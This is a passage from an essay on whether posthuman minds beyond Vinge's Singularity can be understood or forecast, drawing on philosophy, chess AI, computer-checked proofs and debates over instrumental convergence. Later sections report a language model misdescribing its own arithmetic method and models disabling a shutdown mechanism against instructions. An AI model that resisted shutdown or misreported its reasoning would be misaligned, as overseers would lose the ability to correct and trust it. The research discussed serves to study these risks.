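Vinge later moved away from this picture. On 19 September 1998, near the end of the debate recorded by Finney and colleagues, he wrote that the change would very likely be as great as the difference between a human and a chimpanzee or a goldfish. Others had suggested calling it a horizon, which moves back as a traveller advances. Vinge objected that this assumes the traveller remains the same person. He compared the change to a four-cell embryo becoming a child. The child includes everything the embryo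 was, but it would be odd to say that the embryo now sees further.

Ten years later he told Orban that he was still more inclined than most people to think nobody could see past the Singularity. He added that this might not matter if people became smarter as they approached it. In 1982 Hans Moravec had told him, "I intend to ride that curve", and that what was going on would be quite clear to him. But this would not help people who stay as they are. Moravec would understand posthumans by gradually becoming one, so whether any human had understood them would depend on whether he still counted as human.

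### A language that nobody could translate

The American philosopher Donald Davidson thought that a completely alien way of thinking was not even a coherent idea. He argued for this in "On the Very Idea of a Conceptual Scheme" (1974), roughly as follows:

1. A way of thinking goes with a language, so two ways of thinking are completely different only if nobody can translate any of one language into the other.
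2. To regard alien noises as a language at all, we have to suppose that the aliens use them to say things that are largely true.
3. Our grasp of what it is for a foreign sentence to be true depends on translation. The German sentence "Schnee ist weiss" is true if and only if snow is white, and anyone who says so has translated it.
4. The idea of a language that is largely true but untranslatable therefore has no content.

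Davidson had a separate argument about partial failures of translation. If a visitor seems to say "it is raining" whenever the sun shines, an interpreter should conclude that she has mistranslated the word for rain, not that the visitor is always wrong about the weather. Interpreters have to assume that speakers are mostly right, which philosophers call the principle of charity. They can identify a disagreement with a speaker only when they already agree with the speaker about many other things.

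If Davidson is right, people could never have good reason to say that a posthuman had thoughts but that none of them could be put into human language. The American philosopher Thomas Nagel objected in *The View from Nowhere* (1986) that there may be thought that people can't recognise as thought. He imagined a world whose inhabitants all have a permanent mental age of nine. They can talk about much of the world, but they will never grasp Maxwell's equations or Gödel's theorem. One of them might wonder whether some truths are beyond their understanding. He would be right, but a follower of Davidson among them would tell him that the idea made no sense. Nagel thought that we could be to some higher beings what these people are to us.

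Davidson's defenders can point out that translation does not fail completely between adults and the children in Nagel's example. Adults could translate everything the children say, and the children could follow adults on most everyday matters, such as breakfast. That is correct, but posthumans could baffle people without being completely untranslatable. Although the children understand much more than a goldfish would, Nagel's example makes Vinge's milder claim quite plausible.

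People might also understand how a mind works without knowing what it is like to have it. Bostrom made this distinction in 1998. If posthumans filled the universe with pleasure, humans might know this and still be unable to imagine the experiences. He thought that in this one sense posthumans could be as incomprehensible to people as people are to goldfish. This limit is real, but it already exists among humans. A woman deaf from birth can know more about acoustics than a violinist without knowing how a violin sounds.

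### Whether every mind must give reasons

Another argument that people could understand posthumans comes from the American philosopher Robert Brandom. In *Making It Explicit* (1994), he treats thinking as dependent on social rules. Anyone who makes a claim takes on commitments and may have to defend them. A woman who says a scarf is red is also committed to its being coloured, and she loses the right to say it is green all over. A parrot that squawks "red" whenever it sees something red has no such commitments, so in Brandom's view it means nothing by the word. Understanding a speaker means keeping track of what she is committed to and what she is entitled to say.

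The Iranian philosopher Reza Negarestani applies ideas of this kind to artificial minds in *Intelligence and Spirit* (2018). He argues that general intelligence develops only among agents who hold one another to norms of reasoning. Such agents could have any sort of body and revise their concepts almost without limit, but they would still have to give reasons and ask for them. If he is right, humans could in principle argue with any posthuman that had a mind.

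Roden calls such views "bounded" posthumanism because they set a limit in advance on how strange posthumans could be. He objects that Brandom's rules depend on interpretation. A noise counts as a challenge to a claim only if someone can interpret it that way, so we cannot work out what other beings might do from what human interpreters would recognise.

He also uses his hyperplastic agent, which can alter any part of itself. People explain one another's behavior in terms of beliefs and desires because these usually last long enough for the explanations to be useful. If an agent could rewrite itself completely at any moment, an observer could infer little from its present beliefs about what it would do next. The agent might have no use for the idea of a belief, even when thinking about itself.

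Roden's example is persuasive for a solitary agent that never restrains itself. A hyperplastic agent that wanted to trade with others would have a reason to keep some of its commitments fixed, and an interpreter could start with those. Negarestani could reply that the solitary agent has no mind, but if it were diverting rivers and dismantling mountains for no discernible purpose, its behaviour would be just as puzzling whether or not we called it a mind. Vinge allowed for this when he suggested that people might not recognise a superhuman creation as an intelligence and might take it for another force of nature.

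### Limits without essences

Roden thinks posthumans could be very strange, but he denies that any mind is beyond human interpretation in principle. He reasons that since there is no human essence, there are no fixed bounds on thought that every human must share. Such bounds might put some minds permanently out of reach, but without them people can extend their powers of interpretation.

This inference fails because a creature without an essence can still be unable to understand some things. On Roden's account, goldfish have no essence either, yet no goldfish will ever follow an interview, because its brain is too small and has the wrong structure. These facts are contingent, but similar facts about human brains might be enough to prevent people from understanding posthumans.

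Roden can answer that people, unlike fish, can change what they are able to understand by building tools or altering their brains. This reply is fair and makes his conclusion true in a weak sense. But someone could also alter a goldfish, step by step, until it understood interviews, and that would not mean that goldfish understand interviews now. Similarly, if a woman needed a largely new brain to understand posthumans, her success would be little evidence that people with unaltered brains could understand them.

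### What grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

No posthumans exist to test these arguments on, but some machines are already far better than people at particular tasks. Researchers have studied whether experts can learn from such machines. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for ideas that emerged when the chess program AlphaZero played against itself and that were new to humans.

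AlphaZero represents each chess position internally as a long list of numbers. The researchers searched these lists for patterns that distinguished the lines of play it chose from the worse ones it had evaluated. Each pattern was a candidate concept. The researchers kept a candidate only if a weaker version of the program could learn it from examples and use it in new positions. They also compared AlphaZero's games with human games and discarded concepts that were already well represented in the human games.

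In the final stage, four leading grandmasters tried to solve puzzles based on the concepts without help, then saw AlphaZero's solutions, and then attempted new puzzles that used the same concepts. All four did better on the new puzzles than on the first set, though some improved much more than others.

The result is evidence against the goldfish comparison, at least for chess. A machine that had never learned from human games found something new, and people learned part of it from examples. But the study had only four players and compared each player's later score with their earlier one, so practice or luck may explain some of the gain. The filters also removed any concept that the weaker program could not learn. The experiment therefore shows that some superhuman knowledge is teachable, but not how much.

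Chess is an easy case, because AlphaZero and the grandmasters play by the same rules and have the same objective. A posthuman might have aims nobody had guessed. The grandmasters learned to find good moves, which is not quite the same as knowing why they are good, and the program gave them no explanations in words.

Language models can explain how they reached an answer, but their explanations are not always accurate. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traced what happened inside Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku when it added 36 and 59. One part of the model estimated the sum, while another worked out that the last digit was 5. When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described a method it had not used, the one taught in schools of adding the units and carrying the 1.

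This example gives people a reason not to trust a posthuman's description of itself just because it makes sense to them. But the researchers did find the real method, which was unfamiliar though not hard to understand. They needed special tools, which they reported gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. That figure depends on how good the tools were at the time as well as how strange the model is, so it cannot show that the rest is beyond human understanding.

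### Proofs that nobody has followed

People can sometimes be certain that a mathematical result is right although nobody understands why. In 2016 the computer scientists Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved a problem about Pythagorean triples, which are sets of three whole numbers such as 3, 4 and 5, for which 3² + 4² = 5². They showed that the numbers from 1 to 7,824 can each be coloured red or blue so that no triple is all one colour, but that this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 7,825. Their proof of the second part took up about 200 terabytes, which would take a person about 127,000 years to read at fifty characters a second without a break. A computer program checked the proof, and nobody has a simple explanation of why the limit falls where it does.

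AI systems may make this situation much more common. In 2024, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students. It wrote its proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a computer check every step. Those problems already had human solutions, but if a system like this proved something new, mathematicians could rely on the result before any of them understood the proof.

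To know what a computer-checked proof proves, a person still has to read the definitions and the final statement, even if nobody reads the thousands of lines between them. Suppose a model's definition of "prime number" accidentally included 1. The model might then prove a theorem that was correct by its own definition but was not the one people wanted, and the computer would accept every step.

Understanding a proof shows people why a theorem is true, while a computer's approval lets them know only that it is true. Euclid showed that there are infinitely many primes by multiplying together any finite list of them and adding 1. The result must have a prime factor that is not on the list, because dividing it by any prime on the list leaves a remainder of 1. Anyone who follows this argument can see why the primes never run out and can try the same method on other problems.

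A posthuman could therefore give people a great deal of reliable knowledge without becoming any easier to understand. This would work best where people could state the question exactly and trust a separate program to check the answer. No such program could check a posthuman's plan for reforming the courts, or its claim that two minds had merged without harm to either.

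## Whether anything beyond the break can be forecast

Predicting something is different from understanding it. Medieval sailors used tide tables centuries before Newton explained the tides, while anyone can grasp how a die works but nobody can say which face will come up. People might therefore be able to predict posthuman minds fairly well without understanding them, or understand them easily and still often be surprised by what they do.

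The claim that nobody can see past the Singularity needs its own support, and two good arguments suggest a limit on forecasting. The philosopher of science Karl Popper argued that people cannot know future discoveries in advance. Roden argues that people cannot work out what a disconnection, the departure of posthumans from the human system, would be like until it happens. Neither argument assumes that posthumans would be cleverer than people.

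### Discoveries that nobody has made yet

Popper made his argument in the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, a book against theories that claim to have found the laws of historical development. His main target was Marx. McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, sets out the five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
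2. No rational or scientific method can predict how scientific knowledge will grow.
3. Nobody can therefore predict the future course of history.
4. There can therefore be no theoretical history comparable to theoretical physics.
5. Historicism, Popper's name for the search for such a theory, therefore fails.

The argument depends mainly on the second step. Popper defended it briefly by saying that we "cannot know today what we shall only know tomorrow". Anyone who could state and prove next year's theorem would already have it. McDonough illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation because the population was growing and the food supply was limited. Malthus could not allow for farming methods that nobody had yet invented.

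A prediction can also defeat itself by adding to what people know. Capitalists could read Marx, learn the weaknesses he had found in their system, and correct them before the revolution he predicted. Forecasts about superintelligence have the same problem, because both the machines and the people who build them can read the forecasts.

Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that Popper's defence makes the second step true by definition. If "future knowledge" means things people will know later but do not know now, then nobody knows them now. But the definition does not guarantee that there will be any such things. In the article's example, a professor tells his class that they will fail some exam questions, because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. He is right about such questions, but the exam might not contain any.

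This is a fair criticism of Popper's claim to have a purely logical argument, but it makes little practical difference. The article itself accepts that earlier centuries produced much knowledge that nobody expected, and that this will probably continue.

A more important distinction is between knowing something and guessing it correctly. Physicists described the Higgs boson in 1964 and detected it in 2012. Popper could say that they did not know it existed until 2012, but they could have made a good guess in 1964 that it did. His argument does not rule out such guesses, and forecasting consists mostly of them.

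Popper admitted that his short defence was not a proof, and he published a longer one in *The Open Universe* in 1982. The blog post *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his summary that no scientific predictor, "whether a human scientist or a calculating machine", can predict its own future results by scientific methods. A machine that tries to calculate today what it will conclude tomorrow has to do tomorrow's work early, and if it finishes, it has reached the conclusion today. The biologist John Maynard Smith called this point reasonable in his review of *The Open Universe* for the London Review of Books. If Popper is right, superintelligences could not foresee their own discoveries either, so their future would be partly hidden from them too.

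Maynard Smith also discusses Popper's use of what scientists now call chaos. In a chaotic system, a tiny difference in the starting conditions can lead to an enormous difference in the result. Suppose a measurement error doubles every day. To be accurate to within one unit after ten days, a forecaster has to measure the starting conditions to within about a thousandth of a unit. For thirty days, she has to measure them to within about a billionth. Measuring a thousand times more precisely gains her only ten more days. She can still know that July will be warmer than January, because that forecast does not depend on the exact starting conditions.

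Together, these arguments imply that nobody can know the content of a discovery before it is made, and that events that depend on that content are very hard to predict. They still allow forecasts that hold whatever anyone discovers. Popper accepted that economists can sometimes predict what will happen under precisely specified conditions, such as a particular tax cut.

His limit has applied ever since people began to learn things, including in 1798, so it does not make the Singularity a special point. But superhuman minds could make the limit matter sooner. If they made a century's worth of discoveries in a year, next year would be about as hard to foresee as the next century is now.

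### Results that appear only when the process runs

Roden's argument rests on diachronic emergence, in which people can learn a result only by letting a process run.

The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, contains a simple example. Each square on an endless grid is either live or dead. At every step, a live square survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are live, and a dead square comes to life if exactly three are. One pattern of five live squares grows and throws off debris for 1,103 steps before it settles down. Nobody knows how to work out that number without running the game.

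But players can know some things about the pattern without running it. Life spreads by at most one square per step, so after 100 steps no live square can be more than 100 squares outside the original pattern. A process can therefore have an emergent result and still obey limits that anyone can state beforehand.

Roden gives two reasons why disconnections would be emergent. Many unrelated technologies might cause one, so describing a possible cause reveals little about the posthumans who would result. And the only sure way to show that an untried technology is feasible is to build a working example. He infers that people have no reliable grounds for thinking any particular technology could lead to a disconnection until that technology is well developed.

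That inference moves from "sure" to "reliable", which mean different things. In August 1945 the United States dropped a uranium bomb on Hiroshima without having tested that design. The physicists were confident, though not certain, because they understood the nuclear reactions and had measured the materials. Those grounds were reliable enough for a correct forecast. Roden could answer that a bomb is much simpler than a new form of life, and that the same physicists could not have calculated the Cold War. This is a good answer, but it makes emergence depend on how complicated the process is. Some parts of a disconnection might then be as predictable as the explosion, even if others were not.

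Simulating a singularity on a computer to forecast its outcome might carry some of the dangers of a real one. Players run the Game of Life to see what happens, and engineers simulate bridges and aircraft. But an accurate simulation of posthumans would have to reproduce their thinking, and a program that did so might itself be a posthuman mind.

Roden limits his conclusion by allowing that people might understand a disconnection after it happens. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, he adds that this kind of emergence happens only once, because people who have seen a process produce a result can predict that result the next time. Anyone who survived the first disconnection of a given kind might therefore find the second easy to forecast.

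### A wall or a fog

In Hanson's 1998 exchange, several contributors attacked the idea that the future beyond the Singularity is completely hidden. Bostrom pointed out that this is a strong claim, because it means that people cannot learn about the world after the Singularity, not merely that they know little about it now. If that were true, nobody would have any reason to try to make the Singularity go well, since they could not tell which present actions would help.

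This shows an inconsistency in people who make the claim and then offer advice, but it does not prove the claim false, because a claim can be unwelcome and still true. Vinge was one of the people who did both. In his 1998 replies he hoped for a slow transition because it would be "ever so much safer", which is a forecast about how different transitions would turn out.

Sandberg thought the most dangerous of the meanings he had distinguished was the Transcension, in which people turn into something unknowable. The idea ended inquiry and encouraged people to see the Singularity as destiny and to feel helpless.

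Hanson agreed and wrote that many of Vinge's admirers regularly scolded anyone who attempted an analysis. He asked Vinge to rebuke them. Vinge replied that he enjoyed speculating about superhumans, and that in a slow transition such speculation would be "a matter of life and death". A few days later, in Finney and colleagues' debate, Vinge wrote that his definition did not specify or restrict the posthuman environment at all. Hanson gave up and concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come when superhumans did.

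Hanson accepted that uploading, faster minds and minds that could alter themselves might "somewhat thicken the fog of possibilities", but he saw no sharp horizon beyond which everything was hidden. If forecasts fail gradually rather than all at once, a forecaster has a reason to find out which ones will survive. Suppose that in ordinary times 5 per cent of the forecasts that still hold fail each year. After ten years, about 60 per cent remain good. If the failure rate then rises to 20 per cent a year, only about 6 per cent of the original forecasts are still good after another ten years.

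Alexander Chislenko, the contributor who advised people to think of themselves as processes, thought that the point beyond which the future becomes unpredictable differs from one observer to another, so he preferred to call it a "Concept Horizon". He thought that nobody had an adequate model even of the civilisation of 1998, and that most people had already reached that point.

### What physics and mathematics exclude

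Michael Nielsen, a physicist who works on quantum computing, argued that prediction requires only that people not give every possible future the same probability. Before the American presidential election of 1996, nobody could be certain that Bill Clinton would beat Bob Dole, but the evidence made it very likely. By this standard, ruling out one outcome is already some progress, and a person who thinks an outcome 60 per cent likely can use that estimate to decide what to do.

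Nielsen then listed things that even a machine in control of the Earth probably could not do. Under special relativity, anyone who could send signals faster than light could also send messages into the past, so he thought such signals were very probably impossible. Quantum mechanics forbids a device that makes perfect copies of unknown quantum states. Physicists noticed this only in 1982, although it follows from facts they had known since the 1920s. People can therefore learn more about the limits of future technology by working out the consequences of physics they already know.

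The speed of light alone lets us forecast that posthumans' use of matter and energy, whatever they are like, cannot keep doubling every two years. Suppose that they spread out from the Earth as fast as light. After 100 years they fill a sphere with a radius of 100 light years. After 1,000 years the radius is ten times as large and the volume a thousand times as large, which is about ten doublings. If their use of matter and energy doubled every two years, it would double 450 times in the 900 years between those dates.

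Nielsen's other example is Succinct Circuit Value, a problem in the theory of computation. A short description specifies a gigantic logical circuit, and the task is to find one of the circuit's outputs. Each unit added to the description can roughly double the size of the circuit. If a description of length 100 specifies 2¹⁰⁰ components, a computer that checks a billion billion components a second needs about 40,000 years to check them all. A computer a million times faster needs about two weeks, but making the description 20 units longer can bring the time back to about 40,000 years.

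Cleverer methods may do better than checking every component, but mathematicians have proved that no method for ordinary computers can solve all such problems efficiently. Nielsen said the same of quantum computers, a plausible claim that is still unproved.

Although Vinge thought the period after the Singularity was unknowable, he had once made a very bold forecast about it. He suggested, or had a fictional character say, that any goal would be attainable if people could state it and measure success objectively. In his reply, he agreed that Nielsen had found good examples of goals that would remain out of reach.

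Nielsen admitted that these limits were arguably not the most interesting ones, and he was unsure whether people could say much about politics, society or the economy. Knowing the speed of light doesn't help a woman predict whether her grandchildren will be free. His examples refute the claim that nobody can know anything about the aftermath, but they don't settle most of the questions people care about.

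### Losing to a stronger chess player

In two 2008 essays, "Belief in Intelligence" and "Expected Creative Surprises", Yudkowsky described how someone who can't predict a clever player's moves can still be confident about the result of the game. Writers on AI later named this combination Vingean uncertainty, after Vinge.

The Elo system, which chess organisations use to rate players, puts numbers on it. If one player's rating is D points higher than another's, the stronger player's expected score is

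E = 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. When D is 400, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.1), or about 0.91. When D is 800, it gives 1/(1 + 0.01), or about 0.99. Over 100 games, the weaker player should expect to score about nine points in the first case and one point in the second.

Suppose the weaker player tries to guess her opponent's moves and gets half of them right. If a game lasts 40 moves, her chance of guessing them all is 0.5⁴⁰, about one in a trillion. She can still be 99 per cent confident that she will lose, though she can predict almost nothing about how. She could not improve her guesses very far without becoming a better player. If she knew what a grandmaster would do in any position, she could make the same moves and play as well as one.

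A chess player's ignorance of a grandmaster's moves differs from ignorance about a random process. Suppose a machine replaced the grandmaster and chose each move at random, using the probabilities she had assigned. She would be just as unsure about each move. But about half of the machine's moves would differ from the grandmaster's, and many would be blunders, so she would have a good chance of winning. The grandmaster's surprises are nearly all bad for her because the grandmaster chooses them to beat her.

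Vinge was probably right that people could not predict the individual actions of minds much cleverer than their own, but they might still be able to predict the results. In chess, the result even becomes more predictable as the difference in ability grows. This answers a simple version of the argument that the future beyond the break cannot be forecast.

The forecast relies on more than the opponent's ability, though. People calculate chess ratings from thousands of recorded games, but nobody has such a record for superintelligences acting in the world. The starting position also matters. A grandmaster who began without a queen or rooks might well lose to a good amateur, because skill can't make up for every disadvantage. The forecast also depends on knowing that the grandmaster is trying to win.

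### When nobody knows the goal

In Yudkowsky's other example, a friend drives him to the airport in a city he doesn't know. He can't predict which way she will turn at each junction, but he can predict that they will arrive at the airport, because he knows she wants to go there. If he didn't know her destination, he could infer from her driving skill only that she would probably reach it.

The chess figures show how uncertainty about the goal affects the forecast. Suppose an observer thinks the stronger player is 60 per cent likely to want to win and 40 per cent likely to want to lose, perhaps to encourage a child. Suppose also that he is as good at losing on purpose as at winning.

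| Rating difference | Expected score if he wants to win | Expected score if he wants to lose | Observer's overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.58 |
| 800 | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.60 |

Doubling the rating difference makes the result nearly certain if the observer knows the player's goal. Otherwise, the overall forecast hardly changes and never rises above 0.60, however strong the player becomes. Greater intelligence makes a mind more likely to get what it wants, but it does not help an observer find out what the mind wants.

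The observer can still expect either a decisive win or a decisive loss, with little in between. Bostrom's "track hypothesis" of 1998 applies this pattern to the whole future. He thought there were fairly few values that the first superintelligence might plausibly serve. Each value would define an attractor, a state of the world that contained as much of that value as possible. Once events had started along a track towards one of these states, they would continue inexorably to its end. A forecaster could then list the tracks and give each a probability, without knowing which one the world would follow.

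The list would be informative only if it were short. If influential people wanted one of five things, and their machines reliably pursued it, a forecaster could describe five possible futures. But people usually want many things in different proportions. With ten values and only three weights for each, there would be 59,049 (3¹⁰) combinations. Many would lead to similar worlds, but Yudkowsky's later work on the fragility of value suggests that some small differences could have enormous effects. The hypothesis also requires the machines to keep their creators' values, and a single serious mistake could prevent that.

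Bostrom recognised two further difficulties. Even someone who knew a given value might find it too hard to calculate which arrangement of matter would contain the most of it. And if several superintelligences competed, perhaps none could bring the world to the arrangement it valued most, though he thought economic reasoning could then predict some of what they did.

### Aims that would serve almost any goal

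The main attempt to forecast a machine's behaviour without knowing its goals starts from the fact that different goals can require the same means. Two drivers heading to different cities both need fuel. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro applied this idea to a robot whose only goal was to play good chess. He argued that, unless its designers took special precautions, the robot would resist being switched off because it could then no longer play. It would also try to copy itself onto other machines and acquire resources, since more computing power would improve its play.

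In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom used the term "instrumental convergence" for the idea that some aims would help an agent reach a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. He listed survival, keeping one's present goals, greater intelligence, better technology and more resources. He warned that a superintelligence's behaviour would still not be easy to predict, because it might pursue these aims by methods no person had thought of. Similarly, a chess player expects her opponent to protect his king without knowing how he will do it.

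One of Bostrom's 1998 forecasts already relied on this reasoning. He expected a superintelligence to send out a spherical wave of colonisation at a substantial fraction of the speed of light, because almost any large goal would benefit from more matter and energy. He was disagreeing with Vinge, who had suggested that people see no aliens because advanced civilisations are too strange to interact with. Astronomers have not seen such a wave. Perhaps nobody has started one close enough to be visible, but the sky would also look empty if advanced minds generally had little interest in expanding.

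The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow examined the theory in *Instrumental Divergence* (2025). He asked what an ideally rational agent would tend to choose if its desires were picked at random. He found that such an agent would tend to favour choices that left less to chance, kept its desires as they were, or gave it more choices later.

An agent with random preferences can be more likely to pick an option that leaves it more choices. Suppose one door leads to a single room and another leads to three, and the agent may enter only one room. If its ranking of the four rooms is random, its favourite is behind the second door three times out of four. But Gallow found no general tendency towards the other aims on Bostrom's list, such as survival or acquiring resources. He concluded that the theory gives at best weak support to Bostrom's view that a superintelligence would be likely to cause a catastrophe.

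This is a serious criticism of anyone who claims to know nothing about a machine's goals. A machine with random goals might have one that its own destruction would achieve. But developers train machines to finish long tasks rather than picking goals at random, and a machine usually has to keep running to finish. Convergence is more plausible for such goals than for random ones, so it is most useful to forecasters who already know roughly what kind of goal a machine has. Developers could also train a machine to value obedience, and that goal might outweigh finishing the task.

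In *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models* (2025), Jeremy Schlatter, Benjamin Weinstein-Raun and Jeffrey Ladish gave thirteen language models a series of simple problems to solve on a computer. Partway through, a message warned that the computer would shut down if the model asked for the next problem. Some models disabled the shutdown mechanism so that they could finish. In the most extreme condition, one model did so in 97 per cent of trials, even though its instructions told it not to interfere. Other models rarely or never resisted, and the wording of the instructions strongly affected how often resistance occurred.

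Confusion about instructions could explain these results, even though the models behaved like Omohundro's chess robot. In *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, which had made one of the models, suspected that the models had received conflicting instructions to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown, and had misjudged which was more important. When the researchers stated clearly that allowing the shutdown came first, the models they tested stopped resisting.

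Even on that explanation, the models removed an obstacle because it would have kept them from finishing a task, which is the kind of conduct the theory predicts. But a forecaster could not have predicted from the theory alone which models would do it or how a few extra words would affect them. She would have needed to know how those models had been trained to weigh their instructions. The math problems were also trivial, and a model disabling a script to finish them is little evidence of what a superintelligence would do with a whole economy.

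### Which forecasts would survive

Forecasts about a posthuman world differ greatly in how much they assume. The following order runs roughly from the most secure to the least.

| Kind of forecast | Example | What it assumes | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical limits | Nobody sends signals faster than light | Present physics is right on this point | A mistake in the physics |
| Competitive pressures | Minds that copy themselves fastest become the most common | Several rivals, whose copies resemble them | One mind in control, or an agreement among the rivals |
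| Convergent aims | A machine protects itself and gathers resources | It has a goal that these things serve | A goal that gives priority to obedience or restraint |
| Values | The world comes to contain what the creators wanted | People know the creators' values, and the machines keep them | A mistake in transferring the values |
| Everyday life | How a posthuman spends an afternoon | Many details of minds and inventions that do not exist yet | An error in any important detail |

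Competitive pressures can make long-term forecasts possible even when nobody understands the competitors. Suppose two kinds of mind begin in equal numbers, and one increases by 2 per cent a year and the other by 1 per cent. After 500 years there are about 138 of the first kind for every one of the second. An observer could predict this from the growth rates without knowing what either kind thought about. The forecast would fail if the slower minds outlawed rapid copying and were strong enough to enforce the ban. Bostrom suspected that there might not be several independent competitors, in which case this method would not apply.

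Everyday life is the hardest to forecast because a description of it combines many separate claims. If a novelist's account of a posthuman afternoon depends on ten independent details, and each has a 70 per cent chance of being right, the whole account has less than a 3 per cent chance of being right. This is a good reason to distrust detailed stories, but a much weaker reason to distrust a forecast that makes only one claim.

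The more secure forecasts are generally less useful. A universe full of happy people and a universe full of park benches would both obey the speed of light, so knowing that limit doesn't help people judge which is more likely. For that they would need to know about values, which are far harder to predict reliably. But unlike the speed of light, values may be something people can influence. For example, an engineer who predicts that a machine will pursue the wrong goal can decide not to switch it on.

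## Whether steady progress counts against a break

An engineer can refuse to switch on a dangerous machine only if she has time to find out that it is dangerous. Max More, a philosopher who helped found the Extropian movement, expected people to have that time. In Hanson's 1998 exchange he predicted "a Surge, not a Singularity", meaning that progress would become much faster but without a sudden jump.

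### Why faster minds might not bring sudden change

Max More doubted that superintelligence would follow quickly once machines reached the human level. Cognitive scientists already have human-level intelligence, and they have not managed to build a higher kind of mind with it. He saw no reason why a machine of the same ability should do much better just because it thought faster. It would still need good ideas about intelligence and would have to run experiments and wait for the results.

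He also thought that even a superintelligence that arrived suddenly would change the world gradually. It would need money and the cooperation of people, companies and other machines, so it would mostly have to work at their speed. Suppose researchers developing a new drug spend two years thinking and eight years running trials. A mind that thought a million times faster would finish the thinking in about a minute, but the trials would still take eight years.

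Vinge expected a fast transition because machines can run simulations faster than brains can. In a passage that Finney and colleagues debated, he called it plausible that the speed-up would look vertical by human standards. Simulation replaces some experiments, since an engineer who can simulate a thousand wings doesn't have to build them. But simulation depends on earlier measurements, and nobody has measured how most untested drugs behave in a human body. So the delays More described would shrink unevenly, almost to nothing in mathematics and much less in medicine.

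The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford made a more general objection in the same exchange. "Every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", he wrote. A stone falling through a vacuum keeps accelerating, but in air the drag grows until the stone's speed levels off. His examples of drag were breakdowns, power failures and the anger of the people left behind. He thought that most of humanity would not take part in a singularity, and that those who did would still depend on everyone else for physical power. Vinge replied that the new minds would probably soon have their own infrastructure. That would remove much of the drag, but Cotra's work on self-sufficiency suggests that machines are still far from having such infrastructure.

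Vinge did not treat a fast transition as certain. When he ranked the possibilities in September 1998, he put a very hard takeoff first and no Singularity at all second, because programmers might fail to manage the complexity of large systems. He placed gentler routes, in which people gradually became cleverer with the help of machines and networks, lower. His worst case was a hard takeoff during an arms race between two states, each convinced that the first to build a superintelligence would win. As each side spied on the other, the race would shrink to a few final hours in which both took enormous risks. In that case, the speed would depend on governments' choices as well as the technology.

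### More and Kurzweil on delays

In *Max More and Ray Kurzweil on the Singularity* (More and Kurzweil, 2002), More gave examples of such delays. Steel mills, electricity and the telephone all took decades to have widespread effects. Businesses had used computers since the mid-twentieth century, but he thought the effect on productivity became clear only in the mid-1990s, when companies reorganised their work around them. He expected different technologies to advance at different rates, "with the slower holding back the faster". He had no formal model of these delays, but guessed that they might postpone the transition by two to twenty years.

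Kurzweil answered that each stage of technology supplies better tools for making the next. He said that two world wars had not slowed the long-run trend and that the Great Depression was only a slight deviation from it. He also thought that people were adopting new inventions faster than before. Hundreds of millions of people were using ChatGPT within three years of its release, which supports this last claim. But More was mainly worried about reorganisation, and reorganising a hospital around a new program is much harder than typing questions into it.

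Some of Kurzweil's own figures support More's case. He estimated that the price-performance of computer processors was doubling every year, while the productivity of software developers doubled about every six years. Over 24 years, processors would improve by a factor of almost 17 million and software development by a factor of only 16. If a project needed both, the software would hold it back. Modern AI has partly escaped this limit because developers train it with large amounts of computing power.

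The exchange also includes Kurzweil's earlier discussion with Moravec about whether the Singularity would be a surge or a wall. Their equations give exponential growth (a surge) if computing power grows in proportion to knowledge, but reach infinity on a finite date (a wall) if it grows with the square of knowledge. Kurzweil attributed the different results to "a rather subtle difference in our assumptions", and that sensitivity is a good reason not to trust either result very far.

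### Improvements that get harder

In 1998 Yudkowsky illustrated runaway growth with computers that design faster computers. The first doubling of speed takes two years. The faster machines then need only one year for the next doubling and six months for the one after that, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

The illustration assumes that every doubling is equally hard. Hanson thought engineers make the easy improvements first, so later ones take more work. If each doubling is twice as hard as the last, the machines' extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and every doubling takes two years. If each is three times as hard, the doublings take two years, then three, then four and a half. Yudkowsky replied that he had meant the example to introduce positive feedback, not to serve as a technical argument.

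As evidence, Hanson also noted that computers had made engineers far more capable without speeding up Moore's law, apparently because the design problems had become harder too. He pointed out that the human economy had sped up enormously over the previous hundred thousand years although brains ran no faster. Processors had become vastly faster during the twentieth century without much change in the rate of progress. Hal Finney suggested that computers might matter only above a threshold of power they had not yet reached. This was a reasonable answer in 1998, but it is less useful if nobody can say where the threshold is.

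In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the intelligence explosion is an extraordinary claim and that its defenders have not supplied the unusually strong evidence it needs. He doubts it because good ideas become harder to find, one slow stage can hold up a whole process, and physical limits eventually apply. He also argues that intelligence may grow much more slowly than the hardware behind it.

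The best-known figure for the first of these reasons comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that keeping Moore's law going takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. Chip density doubled about twenty times over the period they studied, so each doubling needed roughly 15 per cent more researchers than the one before.

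That increase would be too small to prevent an explosion if the chips did the research themselves. If twice the computing power could do the work of twice as many researchers, each doubling of computing power would double the research effort, while the next doubling would require only 15 per cent more effort. Thorstad's case therefore depends more on his other reasons, especially that some stages of the process are slow. A chip factory takes years to build, and even a million extra researchers could do little to speed up physical steps such as the setting of concrete.

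### Altman's gentle version

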